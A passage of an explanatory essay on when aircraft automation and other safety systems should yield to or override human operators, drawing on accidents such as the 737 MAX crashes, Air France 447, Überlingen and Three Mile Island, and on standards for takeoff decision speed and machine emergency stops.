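| 05:40:14 | None | The captain trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
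| 05:40:22 | MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 7 seconds | The captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, cutting MCAS short | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | None | The crew turned off the stabilizer motor | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commanded more nose-down trim, with no effect | Both pilots began pulling on the columns | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 | The overspeed warning continued | The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working | About 2.3 |
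| 05:43:11 | None | The crew had turned the motor back on and trimmed nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 5 seconds | The crew pulled with about 100 pounds of force | 2.3 to 1.0 |

When the recording ended, 23 seconds after the last activation, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down and flying at 500 knots. All 157 people on board died.

The crew used the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but the stabilizer was already at half its earlier setting. The captain's nine seconds of trim had undone only the second MCAS push. The switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the airspeed soon passed 340 knots. At such speeds, air pressure on a badly trimmed tail can make the wheel too hard to turn. For two and a half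 minutes, the crew pulled back on the controls with an average of 94 pounds of force. They probably turned the electric trim back on because they could not hold the nose up any other way, which let MCAS act again.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, according to the Ethiopian report quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB objected that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the accident, and thought a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. It also argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but had not required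 formal training.

The NTSB has a point, since the crew of the flight before Lion Air 610 had used the same switches to save the same type of aircraft. According to an FAA directive issued after Lion Air 610, pilots could also use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching off the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew left out most of that step. But they had to get the order right within seconds, with one column shaking and a voice warning them not to sink. In 2019, the NTSB itself found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS trim without reproducing the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

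After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false angle reading. Boeing also limited its total effect so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but a disagreement is enough to keep MCAS off, and would have kept it off in both accidents. If both sensors failed in the same way, a pilot could still keep control by pulling back, which is what most pilots do when the nose drops.

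### China Airlines 140: a mode the crew had selected

In the accident at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the autopilot of an Airbus A300-600R trimmed against the pilot. No sensor was faulty. The crew had selected go-around mode by mistake, so this is only partly a case of an aircraft acting against pilots who were right.

The first officer triggered go-around mode at about 1,000 feet while flying the approach by hand. The engines sped up and the aircraft leveled off above its path to the runway. The captain noticed and told the first officer to cancel the mode. It was still on about 13 seconds after it was triggered, when the crew engaged the autopilot while the first officer pushed the column forward. The autopilot moved the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

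The crew disconnected the autopilot about half a minute after engaging it, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. At about 570 feet, another automatic function detected a high angle of attack and increased thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so more thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and decided to go around after all. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

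Pushing the control column forward was a sensible way to continue the landing, and it was dangerous for the autopilot to oppose the push for that long. But the crew had given conflicting commands through the autopilot mode and the column. They could have ended the conflict by selecting another mode or pressing the disconnect button on the control wheel. Letting the autopilot complete the go-around would also have been safe. Japan's investigators criticized both the crew's handling and the design.

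In most other modes, a firm push or pull on the column disconnected this autopilot. Airbus had omitted this function from the landing and go-around modes, presumably so that an accidental push near the ground would not disconnect the autopilot. In June 1993, after earlier incidents in which pilots and autopilots had made opposing control inputs in this way, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. Airbus only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. French regulators made it mandatory after the crash.

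The modification let pilots disconnect the autopilot without knowing which mode was active. It would probably have disconnected the autopilot at Nagoya before the stabilizer had moved far, since the first officer was already pushing hard. The 400-foot limit kept some of the original protection against accidental disconnection close to the ground.

### US Airways 1549: a softened pull above the river

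On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The sensors were working and the envelope protection was fully active.

The NTSB's 2010 report found that Sullenberger pulled the sidestick back progressively below 100 feet, and held it against its rear stop in the last 50 feet, to raise the nose and soften the impact. The aircraft was flying slowly enough for stall protection to be active. A feature of that protection, which damps slow swings in speed and height, weakened the response to his pull, so the aircraft did not reach the highest angle of attack that the protection would otherwise have allowed.

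The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed when Airbus certified the A320 for ditching. The impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water in. Each extra tenth of a g held for one second would have slowed the descent by about 3 feet per second, so a slightly higher nose could have made a noticeable difference. But the pilot pulled back very late, when the angle of attack was already high. The NTSB attributed the difficulty in raising the nose partly to the aircraft's low speed on the approach.

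The damping therefore probably made the impact somewhat harder without changing who survived. The NTSB also credited the protection with letting Sullenberger pull all the way back without risking a stall, which could have been much worse than a hard landing. The board recommended that airlines teach Airbus pilots how the protection can weaken their pitch commands.

### How quickly can a pilot remove a protection?

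The fault on Qantas 72 also occurred on two other Qantas flights, neither of which dived. In September 2006, a crew noticed an intermittent fault light and switched off the faulty unit's air data after 30 minutes. On Qantas 72, in October 2008, the crew had no such light, no procedure and only two minutes before the first dive. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to find the right switch in time. In December 2008, another crew followed a new Airbus procedure and switched off the air data after 28 seconds. Three flights are too few to show that the procedure prevented a dive, but they suggest that crews act much faster when they know which switch to use.

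A switch that turns off the protection is less useful when the conflict lasts only seconds. The captain of Qantas 72 could not have reached one in the 1.8 seconds when the stick had no effect, and the crew had no reason to suspect the flight controls until the nose dropped. Only a better check on the sensor data could have prevented that dive. The switch matters more when a false reading persists, as it did on Lufthansa 1829 and in both 737 MAX accidents.

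The changes made to the A300-600R's autopilot and to MCAS let pilots override them by pushing or pulling on the controls, as pilots are likely to do anyway. The changes also make the automation more likely to yield when it shouldn't. A false reading makes the pilot work harder under soft protection, but it can take away the pilot's control under hard protection. Any estimate of a hard limit's benefits must therefore subtract the harm it does when it acts on false data.

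The accidents are mixed evidence for soft protection. Pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time with a thumb switch, yet 346 people died in the two MCAS crashes. Nobody died on Qantas 72 or Lufthansa 1829, where hard protections also acted on false data. On Qantas 72, the software moved the elevator by at most 10 degrees at high altitude and returned control within three seconds. MCAS moved the whole stabilizer, could do so again five seconds after each pilot correction, and began acting on Ethiopian 302 at about 1,500 feet above the airfield.

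## What can automation do when the pilot is mistaken or unconscious?

Aircraft have also carried out commands that were certain to cause a crash, or handed over to crews who then lost control. Software that yielded less readily might have prevented some of these accidents, but engineers have had more success with systems that act only when the pilot has stopped responding or has almost no time left to react.

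### Air France 447: the protection switched off

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings began to disagree. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from normal law to a version of alternate law without stall protection.

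The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the crew had kept the nose and thrust where they were. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The copilot held the stick back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

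In normal law, the computers would have limited the same pull to just short of a stall. In alternate law, they allowed the stall and kept trimming the aircraft to match the pilot's commands. This moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, which made recovery harder.

The stall warning then misled the crew. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. As the stall deepened, air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings, because the vanes need a firm airflow to line up with. Without a valid angle, the stall warning stopped, even though the stall was worse. When the copilot eased the stick forward, which was the right action, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning came back. Pulling the stick back could silence it again.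 France's accident investigators, the BEA, recommended a review of this logic.

Airbus designed the stall protection to switch off in this situation because it depends on the Mach number, which the computers calculate from the same probes that had iced up. With bad data, it could have pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, as it had on Qantas 72 eight months earlier. But the design left the crew without protection when they were most likely to be startled. A better design would have a second source of data, like the Boeing 787, which can estimate its airspeed from the angle of attack when the probes fail.

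### The 737 MAX software inquiry

In 2026, the FAA reviewed a much milder case of automation disengaging. Vertical navigation, or VNAV, is an autopilot mode that follows the altitudes and speeds in the stored flight plan. On 737 MAX aircraft with newer software, VNAV can disengage if the crew abandons a precision approach, goes around and then changes the flight plan. The autopilot keeps flying in a simpler mode, such as one that holds a set rate of climb. AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the pilots then have to manage the altitude and speed limits themselves.

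The fault first appeared in service at the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024, according to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026). Boeing decided three months later that it was not a safety issue, but reopened the question after hearing more from airlines. On 2 October 2026, an FAA review board also found no safety concern, reasoning that pilots keep full control and that the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous" (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*).

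The board's finding rests mostly on the indications. Full control is less reassuring, because the crew of Air France 447 also had it but lacked a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. Some people in the industry still worry about the extra work, since the fault appears while a crew is preparing for a second landing attempt, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Boeing’s 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* (2026). Ostrower found that US airlines had already avoided the newer software for years because of this and other glitches. Boeing has given airlines interim procedures. In September, it expected to have a permanent fix in 2028 but was trying to speed that up.

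### Germanwings 9525: a valid command to descend

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the flight deck. The copilot locked the door, then changed the autopilot's selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot flew a steady descent for about ten minutes while the captain tried to get back in. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the copilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

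Envelope protection did not activate because the wings were level and the speed and angle of attack stayed within their limits. The ground-proximity system detected the danger and warned the crew to pull up, but it could not control the aircraft.

A simple check could have caught the command, because no aircraft crossing the Alps has a good reason to descend to 100 feet. An autopilot with a terrain map could reject any altitude below the ground ahead, which would help a crew that entered the wrong number by accident. The check would not have stopped this copilot, who could have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down by hand. To stop a determined pilot, the aircraft would have to take the controls away from someone who is awake and competent. After the crash, European regulators instead recommended that airlines keep two people on the flight deck at all times, and relaxed the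 advice a year later.

### Air India 171: who or what moved the switches?

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 lost thrust seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. It crashed into a hostel, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. According to Ryan's summary of it in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026), the two fuel control switches went from run to cutoff about one second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other denied doing it. The switches went back to run about ten seconds after the cutoff. One engine began to recover, and the other relit but did not recover before the recording ended.

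The AAIB has not said what moved the switches. In July 2026, it told India's Supreme Court that its report would be ready by October (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026). On 19 November, the court gave the government two more weeks to finish the investigation (IANS, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion*, 2026).

Some of the evidence points to a deliberate act. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, and brackets on either side protect the switches from accidental knocks. *Indien* (2026), from the German news site aero.de, reports that US investigators suspected early on that the captain had moved the switches. In July 2025, the head of the FAA said he was very confident that the fuel control unit had no mechanical problem, and he ruled out an accidental movement.

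Other evidence suggests that a fault is possible. In 2018, the FAA warned that the locking feature on some of these switches might disengage. The warning was only advisory, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. A pilots' federation has asked the AAIB to consider the findings of a US firm.

News reports have also disagreed about which aircraft's fuel switch was tested. In July 2026, the Indian government announced that an examination of a switch's locking mechanism had found "no abnormality". IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presented the switch as the crashed aircraft's, but The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) traced the test to a pilot's complaint about a different flight, from Heathrow to Bengaluru, in February 2026. The complaint came eight months after the crash, so the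 result probably reveals little about the aircraft that crashed.

### Should software question a fuel cutoff?

A 787 cuts off fuel to an engine when a pilot moves its fuel switch to cutoff. If that would leave a low-flying aircraft without engine thrust, software could instead keep the fuel flowing for a few seconds and sound an alert. A pilot who intended the cutoff could confirm it at once.

Crews have shut down working engines by mistake before. In 1987, the captain of a Delta Boeing 767 climbing out of Los Angeles accidentally shut off both engines, and the crew restarted them only a few hundred feet above the Pacific. In 2015, a TransAsia ATR 72 lost power in one engine after leaving Taipei. The crew shut down the other one, and 43 people died. An alert might have helped on Air India 171 too, because one pilot noticed the cutoff quickly. If the engines had kept their fuel for those ten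 seconds, they might never have lost thrust.

The delay would also do little harm just after takeoff, because airline crews generally climb to at least 400 feet before they shut down an engine, even one that is on fire.

But pilots sometimes have good reason to cut off both engines. If both fail in flight, the first step for restarting them on many Boeing aircraft is to move both switches to cutoff and then back to run. The software would have to detect that the engines had already failed, and an error would delay an urgent restart. After a crash landing, the crew has to cut the fuel immediately so that people can get out. The software could also fail and keep an engine running. After an engine on a Qantas A380 burst in 2010, damaged wiring left the crew unable to shut down another engine after landing, and firefighters needed hours to stop it with foam.

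How much the software would help also depends on the cause. It would catch a slip and might catch a false signal from a faulty switch, but it wouldn't help with a fault further down the fuel system. A pilot who wanted to crash could press the confirm button, although the alert would give the other pilot a few seconds to object.

A short delay that ends when the pilot confirms, and applies only in the first minute or so of flight, therefore looks easier to defend than a refusal. But airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, and only a handful of known accidents would have triggered the delay, so the software would have to be extremely reliable to prevent more harm than it caused.

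### Preventing F-16s from hitting the ground

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness when g-forces drain blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Pilots also hit the ground while awake, because they have lost track of which way is up or are concentrating on a target. Collisions with the ground have accounted for about three quarters of deaths among F-16 pilots.

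In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It can take control from the pilot, roll the wings level and pull up at about 5 g.

The system continuously checks whether the aircraft would still clear the ground if the recovery began now. It predicts the path of a full recovery from the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, using a model of how the F-16 handles. It then compares that path with a stored terrain map, allowing for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position. As the margin shrinks, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other. They meet when the predicted path reaches the safety buffer, and the system starts the recovery. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

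The designers ranked their goals:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The order of the goals determines which takes priority when they conflict, and collision avoidance comes last even though it is the system's purpose. If the system detects a fault in its own data, it must not intervene, even though the pilot might then hit the ground. MCAS, by contrast, intervened when its single sensor failed. The second goal also supports the third, because pilots tend to turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

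The pilot can stop a recovery at any point by pressing a paddle switch on the stick. An unconscious pilot won't press it, so the switch barely weakens the protection. It lets a conscious pilot break off a mistaken recovery, such as one caused by an error in the terrain map.

The best-known save came in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft rolled into a steep dive with its afterburner lit while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS began the pull-up below 9,000 feet, at about 650 knots. The student woke up during the recovery and also pulled back on the stick.

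By 2023, the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten aircraft. The count involves some guesswork, because a disoriented pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The Arizona case is less doubtful because the student was unconscious until the recovery was under way and had very little time left.

### Emergency descent and autoland

Loss of cabin pressure can disable a crew gradually, and the lack of oxygen often leaves them unaware that anything is wrong. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurize after leaving Cyprus. The pilots passed out, and the autopilot flew the programmed route to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

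Automatic emergency descent can help when the pilots are unconscious. On the Airbus A350, if the cabin pressure falls too low and the pilots do not react to a warning, the autopilot descends to a height where people can breathe, or to the lowest height that clears the terrain. Some Gulfstream business jets have a similar function. These systems give the pilots a chance to wake up, but they do not land the aircraft.

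Emergency autoland can land an aircraft when the pilot is unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft, chooses a runway based on distance, runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It reports what it is doing to air traffic control by radio, explains the situation to the passengers, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself, for example when the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. A pilot can cancel it with one press of the autopilot disconnect button, and a passenger can restart it if that was a mistake.

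Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The announcement was wrong. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have cancelled the landing, but chose to leave the system on because they were over mountains in winter with a pressurization failure. The flight shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency. It is weaker evidence that the system can detect an incapacitated pilot, because it classified two capable pilots as incapacitated. The mistake did no harm because the pilots could have taken over at any moment.

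### How can an aircraft tell incapacity from intent?

None of these systems measures whether the pilot is conscious. Each one infers it from something else.

| System | What starts it | How a pilot stops it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted recovery path reaches the buffer above the terrain | Presses a switch on the stick | The map or the aircraft's position is wrong |
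| Automatic emergency descent | Cabin pressure is low and nobody responds to the warning | Takes over from the autopilot | The crew is busy, not unconscious |
| Emergency autoland | Someone presses the button, cabin pressure is low, or the pilot stops responding | Presses the autopilot disconnect button | A confused pilot cancels it |

Emergency descent and autoland systems rely partly on a pilot's failure to respond. A pilot who does not answer a warning may be unconscious, but may also be dealing with something more urgent. A countdown helps distinguish these cases, and a loss of cabin pressure leaves enough time for one. An easy cancel button then lets the pilot correct most false alarms. But a pilot who is short of oxygen may feel fine and cancel a descent that would have saved everyone on board.

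Auto GCAS almost entirely avoids having to determine whether the pilot is conscious. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, and the aircraft is about to do so whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at a target.

This works only because the system waits before taking over. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots toward flat ground. If its wings are level and it reaches 5 g instantly, pulling out takes about 590 feet. The aircraft loses about 380 feet every second, so a system that acted five seconds early would take over at about 2,500 feet. Pilots practicing attacks may dive through that height on purpose and pull out in good time. A capable pilot in the same dive would have pulled up before reaching 600 feet.

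Each second that passes without a pull-up is evidence that the pilot cannot or will not act. Earlier flight tests suggested that pilots rarely objected to a recovery that began within about 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. If the recovery began sooner, the system would start to interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

Waiting also uses up the margin for error. The buffer above the terrain has to cover every error in the map, the position and the model of the aircraft, or the recovery fails. But if the buffer is too large, the system goes back to interrupting capable pilots.

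Waiting to intervene helps less in an airliner, which rolls more slowly than a fighter and has a structural limit of about 2.5 g. When a mountain rises ahead more steeply than the aircraft can climb, the last chance to climb over it may come tens of seconds before impact. At that moment, a competent crew flying into a mountain airport may be planning a turn that the software has no information about.

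The F-16's design would not have stopped the Germanwings copilot either, because he could have held down the override switch until the aircraft hit the mountain. In 2006, Boeing patented an autopilot that nobody on board could switch off, to defend against hijackers. Such a system might have saved Germanwings 9525, but the crew could not take back control if it were using a wrong position or a false sensor reading.

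## When is stopping halfway worse than finishing?

An action passes its point of no return when breaking it off becomes worse than completing it. A stop that could prevent an accident before that point may cause one if ordered a few seconds later. Stopping can also be dangerous when someone else is relying on the action, as when two aircraft on a collision course have to move in opposite directions. Airlines, nuclear plants and factories have rules for such cases.

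### Takeoff decision speed

As an airliner accelerates for takeoff, it needs more room to stop and has less runway left. Before each flight, the crew therefore obtains V1, the takeoff decision speed. This is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue after an engine fails and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, gives 15 feet as the minimum on a wet runway.

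Several accident investigation agencies still call V1 the "decision speed," according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The name is slightly misleading. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* warns that the pilot must already have decided by then. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will be going faster than V1 when braking begins.

Suppose V1 is 150 knots (253 feet per second), the aircraft is gaining 4 knots every second, and the brakes can slow it by about 6 knots every second. The runway left at V1 is exactly long enough to stop. The figures below exclude the time the pilot needs to apply the brakes and cut the thrust.

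| Braking begins | Speed at that moment | Runway needed beyond the V1 point | Speed at the end of the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| At V1 | 150 knots | 3,200 feet | 0 |
| 1 second later | 154 knots | 3,630 feet | 55 knots |
| 2 seconds later | 158 knots | 4,080 feet | 78 knots |

One second of delay sends the aircraft off the end of the runway at 55 knots, because braking removes most of the speed in the last part of the stop. It would have needed another 430 feet to slow to zero. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds a margin to the required stopping distance, equal to two seconds of travel at V1, but according to the FAA guide, this margin is for moving the levers, not for deciding whether to stop.

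Had the pilot continued with all engines working, the aircraft would have crossed the end of the runway at about 150 feet.

Through 2003, Western-built jets made about 430 million takeoffs, and the FAA guide estimates that crews aborted one in 3,000. It lists 97 aborts that ended in an overrun accident or serious incident. Crews began 55 percent of these aborts above V1, and the engines could still deliver full power in more than three quarters of the 97. In one case, a side window opened four knots above V1. The crew braked, and the aircraft ran into a blast fence and caught fire.

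According to the guide, about half of the 97 aircraft could have taken off safely. The guide acknowledges that this judgment was made in hindsight, but the reverse error, choosing to continue in an aircraft that then cannot fly, seems to be very rare. The guide found almost no airline flights where this happened, and such a crash would be hard to overlook.

V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the wind, the flaps and the state of the runway. A crew can't calculate it while covering 250 feet every second, and few airlines tell their crews how much spare runway they have. The fault that makes a pilot want to stop can also make stopping harder. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* notes that burst tires have prompted crews to abort when they should have continued, and that a burst tire also weakens the braking. The FAA guide therefore recommends treating V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain.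 At many airlines, the captain takes a hand off the thrust levers at V1, which makes it harder to abort on impulse.

The rule's one exception is for an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. In March 2017, the captain of a chartered MD-83 near Detroit pulled back to take off, but the nose did not rise because strong wind had jammed an elevator while the aircraft was parked. The captain braked well above V1 and the aircraft ran off the runway, but all 116 people on board survived. An instructor in the other seat had the authority to overrule the captain but let the stop continue, which probably ended better than a struggle over the controls would have. The NTSB credited both pilots.

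### Überlingen: two good plans that failed together

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. These instructions, called resolution advisories, depend on the two aircraft not moving the same way.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a third aircraft on another screen and radio frequency. Maintenance work on the radar system had disabled the visual warning of conflicts. The timeline follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

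| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The pilot starts down just as TCAS instructs the crew to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend |
| 34 | | The pilot starts down |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb instruction, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
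| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. The collision would also not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS.

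The Tupolev crew had reasons for continuing to descend. They had already begun the descent when the advisory came, their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were contradictory. But the controller didn't know about either advisory, and the crew failed to consider that the other aircraft was probably receiving the opposite instruction.

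Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in a similar way in January 2001. One captain had begun to descend on a controller's mistaken order and kept descending when TCAS called for a climb, partly for fear of stalling with the engines at idle. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS advisory required.

In November 2003, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, gave TCAS advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Pilots may disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Europe's air traffic agency, EUROCONTROL, held that advisories outrank everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported. Engineers also made the software better at reversing both advisories when one aircraft is moving the wrong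 way, so TCAS depends less on both crews following the first ones.

The rule exists because the controller and the pilots lack some of the relevant information, and the controller may not even know that an advisory exists. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) points out that a pilot who ignores an advisory also endangers the people in the other aircraft.

Even so, pilots often follow advisories poorly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (EUROCONTROL, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of European radar data. Eight seconds after the advisory, 38 percent of pilots were complying by one scoring method and 55 percent by another.

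The lower figure probably understates how many pilots responded correctly. TCAS assumes that pilots take five seconds to react and then change their vertical speed at a quarter of a g. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who responded exactly as the designers expected would just miss the eight-second mark. Under the more generous method, which allows for this, a further 31 percent of pilots moved the right way but too weakly.

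The results are worse for advisories to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen. Compliance with these never exceeded 33 percent by either method, even after 12 or 16 seconds. By the more generous method, about 5 percent of pilots moved in the opposite direction. Some of these cases may be measurement errors, because radar data reach the trackers only every four seconds. The study also did not look into the pilots' reasons. But the results suggest that hesitant or incomplete responses are now a much more common problem than open disobedience. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, which should help with hesitation, and the crew can still disconnect the autopilot.

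### Nuclear safety systems and Three Mile Island

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, it still needs cooling to reach a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. Its fuel at first gives off heat at about 6 percent of full power, enough to melt the core if the cooling fails.

US nuclear regulations incorporated the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems. The standard requires that once a protective action has started, automatically or by hand, the intended sequence "shall continue until completion". After that, only a deliberate act by an operator can return the system to normal.

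Suppose low pressure in the reactor starts the emergency cooling pumps, and the water they add raises the pressure just above the trigger point. The rule keeps the pumps running through this brief recovery. Otherwise, they could repeatedly stop, let the pressure fall and start again.

The same clause still allows designers to provide for deliberate intervention by operators. The rule keeps a protective action from ending by itself or by accident, but does not make it a hard protection.

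Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania interrupted automatic emergency cooling on 28 March 1979. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators had stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

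The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. They had been trained never to let the tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps had started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the reactor was losing water through the stuck valve, and the level in the tank was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

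This was mistaken yielding, and the completion rule would not have prevented it, since the operators acted deliberately. Designers could have locked the operators out, but the pumps sometimes start when they aren't needed, and cold water at high pressure can crack a reactor vessel. Regulators instead told operators of similar reactors when they could stop the pumps. One main condition was that the water in the reactor be at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island, the water was close to boiling, so that test would have shown the operators that they were wrong.

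### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers face the opposite worry, that a machine will keep moving after someone has told it to stop. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** the machine's motors lose power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and then lose power.
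- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power.

Cutting a machine's power can be dangerous. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, while a motor that brakes the blade can stop it in seconds. A robot that holds a steel plate with an electromagnet will drop the plate if the magnet loses power. A category 2 stop can hold a load in place, but a fault could set the machine moving again. The standard therefore allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, and the designer chooses between them by assessing beforehand how each would affect people nearby.

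In a category 1 stop, the machine responds to the command at once, even though it keeps moving for a moment. The person who presses the button wants the danger to end, and freezing in place may not achieve that. Likewise, an aircraft that breaks off a landing has to climb, and a half-finished computer task may need cleanup before it is safe to leave.

A machine that is allowed to keep moving so that it can stop safely could also move for too long, for instance if the braking fails. Many motor controllers therefore have a timer that cuts the power after a delay just long enough for a safe stop, whether or not the machine has come to rest.

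### Who decides that the point has passed?

Finishing is justified when stopping would do more harm and the machine has no other way to reach a safe state. The case for finishing is stronger if little of the action remains. A takeoff is over within seconds of V1, while a process that lasts hours usually has places where it can pause. The case is also stronger if others have already acted on the expectation that the action will continue, as the Boeing crew had at Überlingen.

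New information can make stopping better than finishing. Above V1, continuing the takeoff is normally better because the aircraft can almost certainly fly, but the captain near Detroit had just learned that the aircraft could not.

The main objection is that a system may be wrong about whether the point has passed. In March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 leaving Melbourne entered a takeoff weight 100 tonnes too low. The computer therefore calculated the wrong thrust setting and the wrong V1, which no longer guaranteed that the aircraft could either stop or take off in the space available. The pilots noticed only near the end of the runway, when the aircraft was slow to lift off and its tail struck the ground. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft ran past the end of the runway and barely got into the air. A machine with the same bad data could reject a command to stop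 while there was still plenty of room, and the person who gave the command would have no time to contest it.

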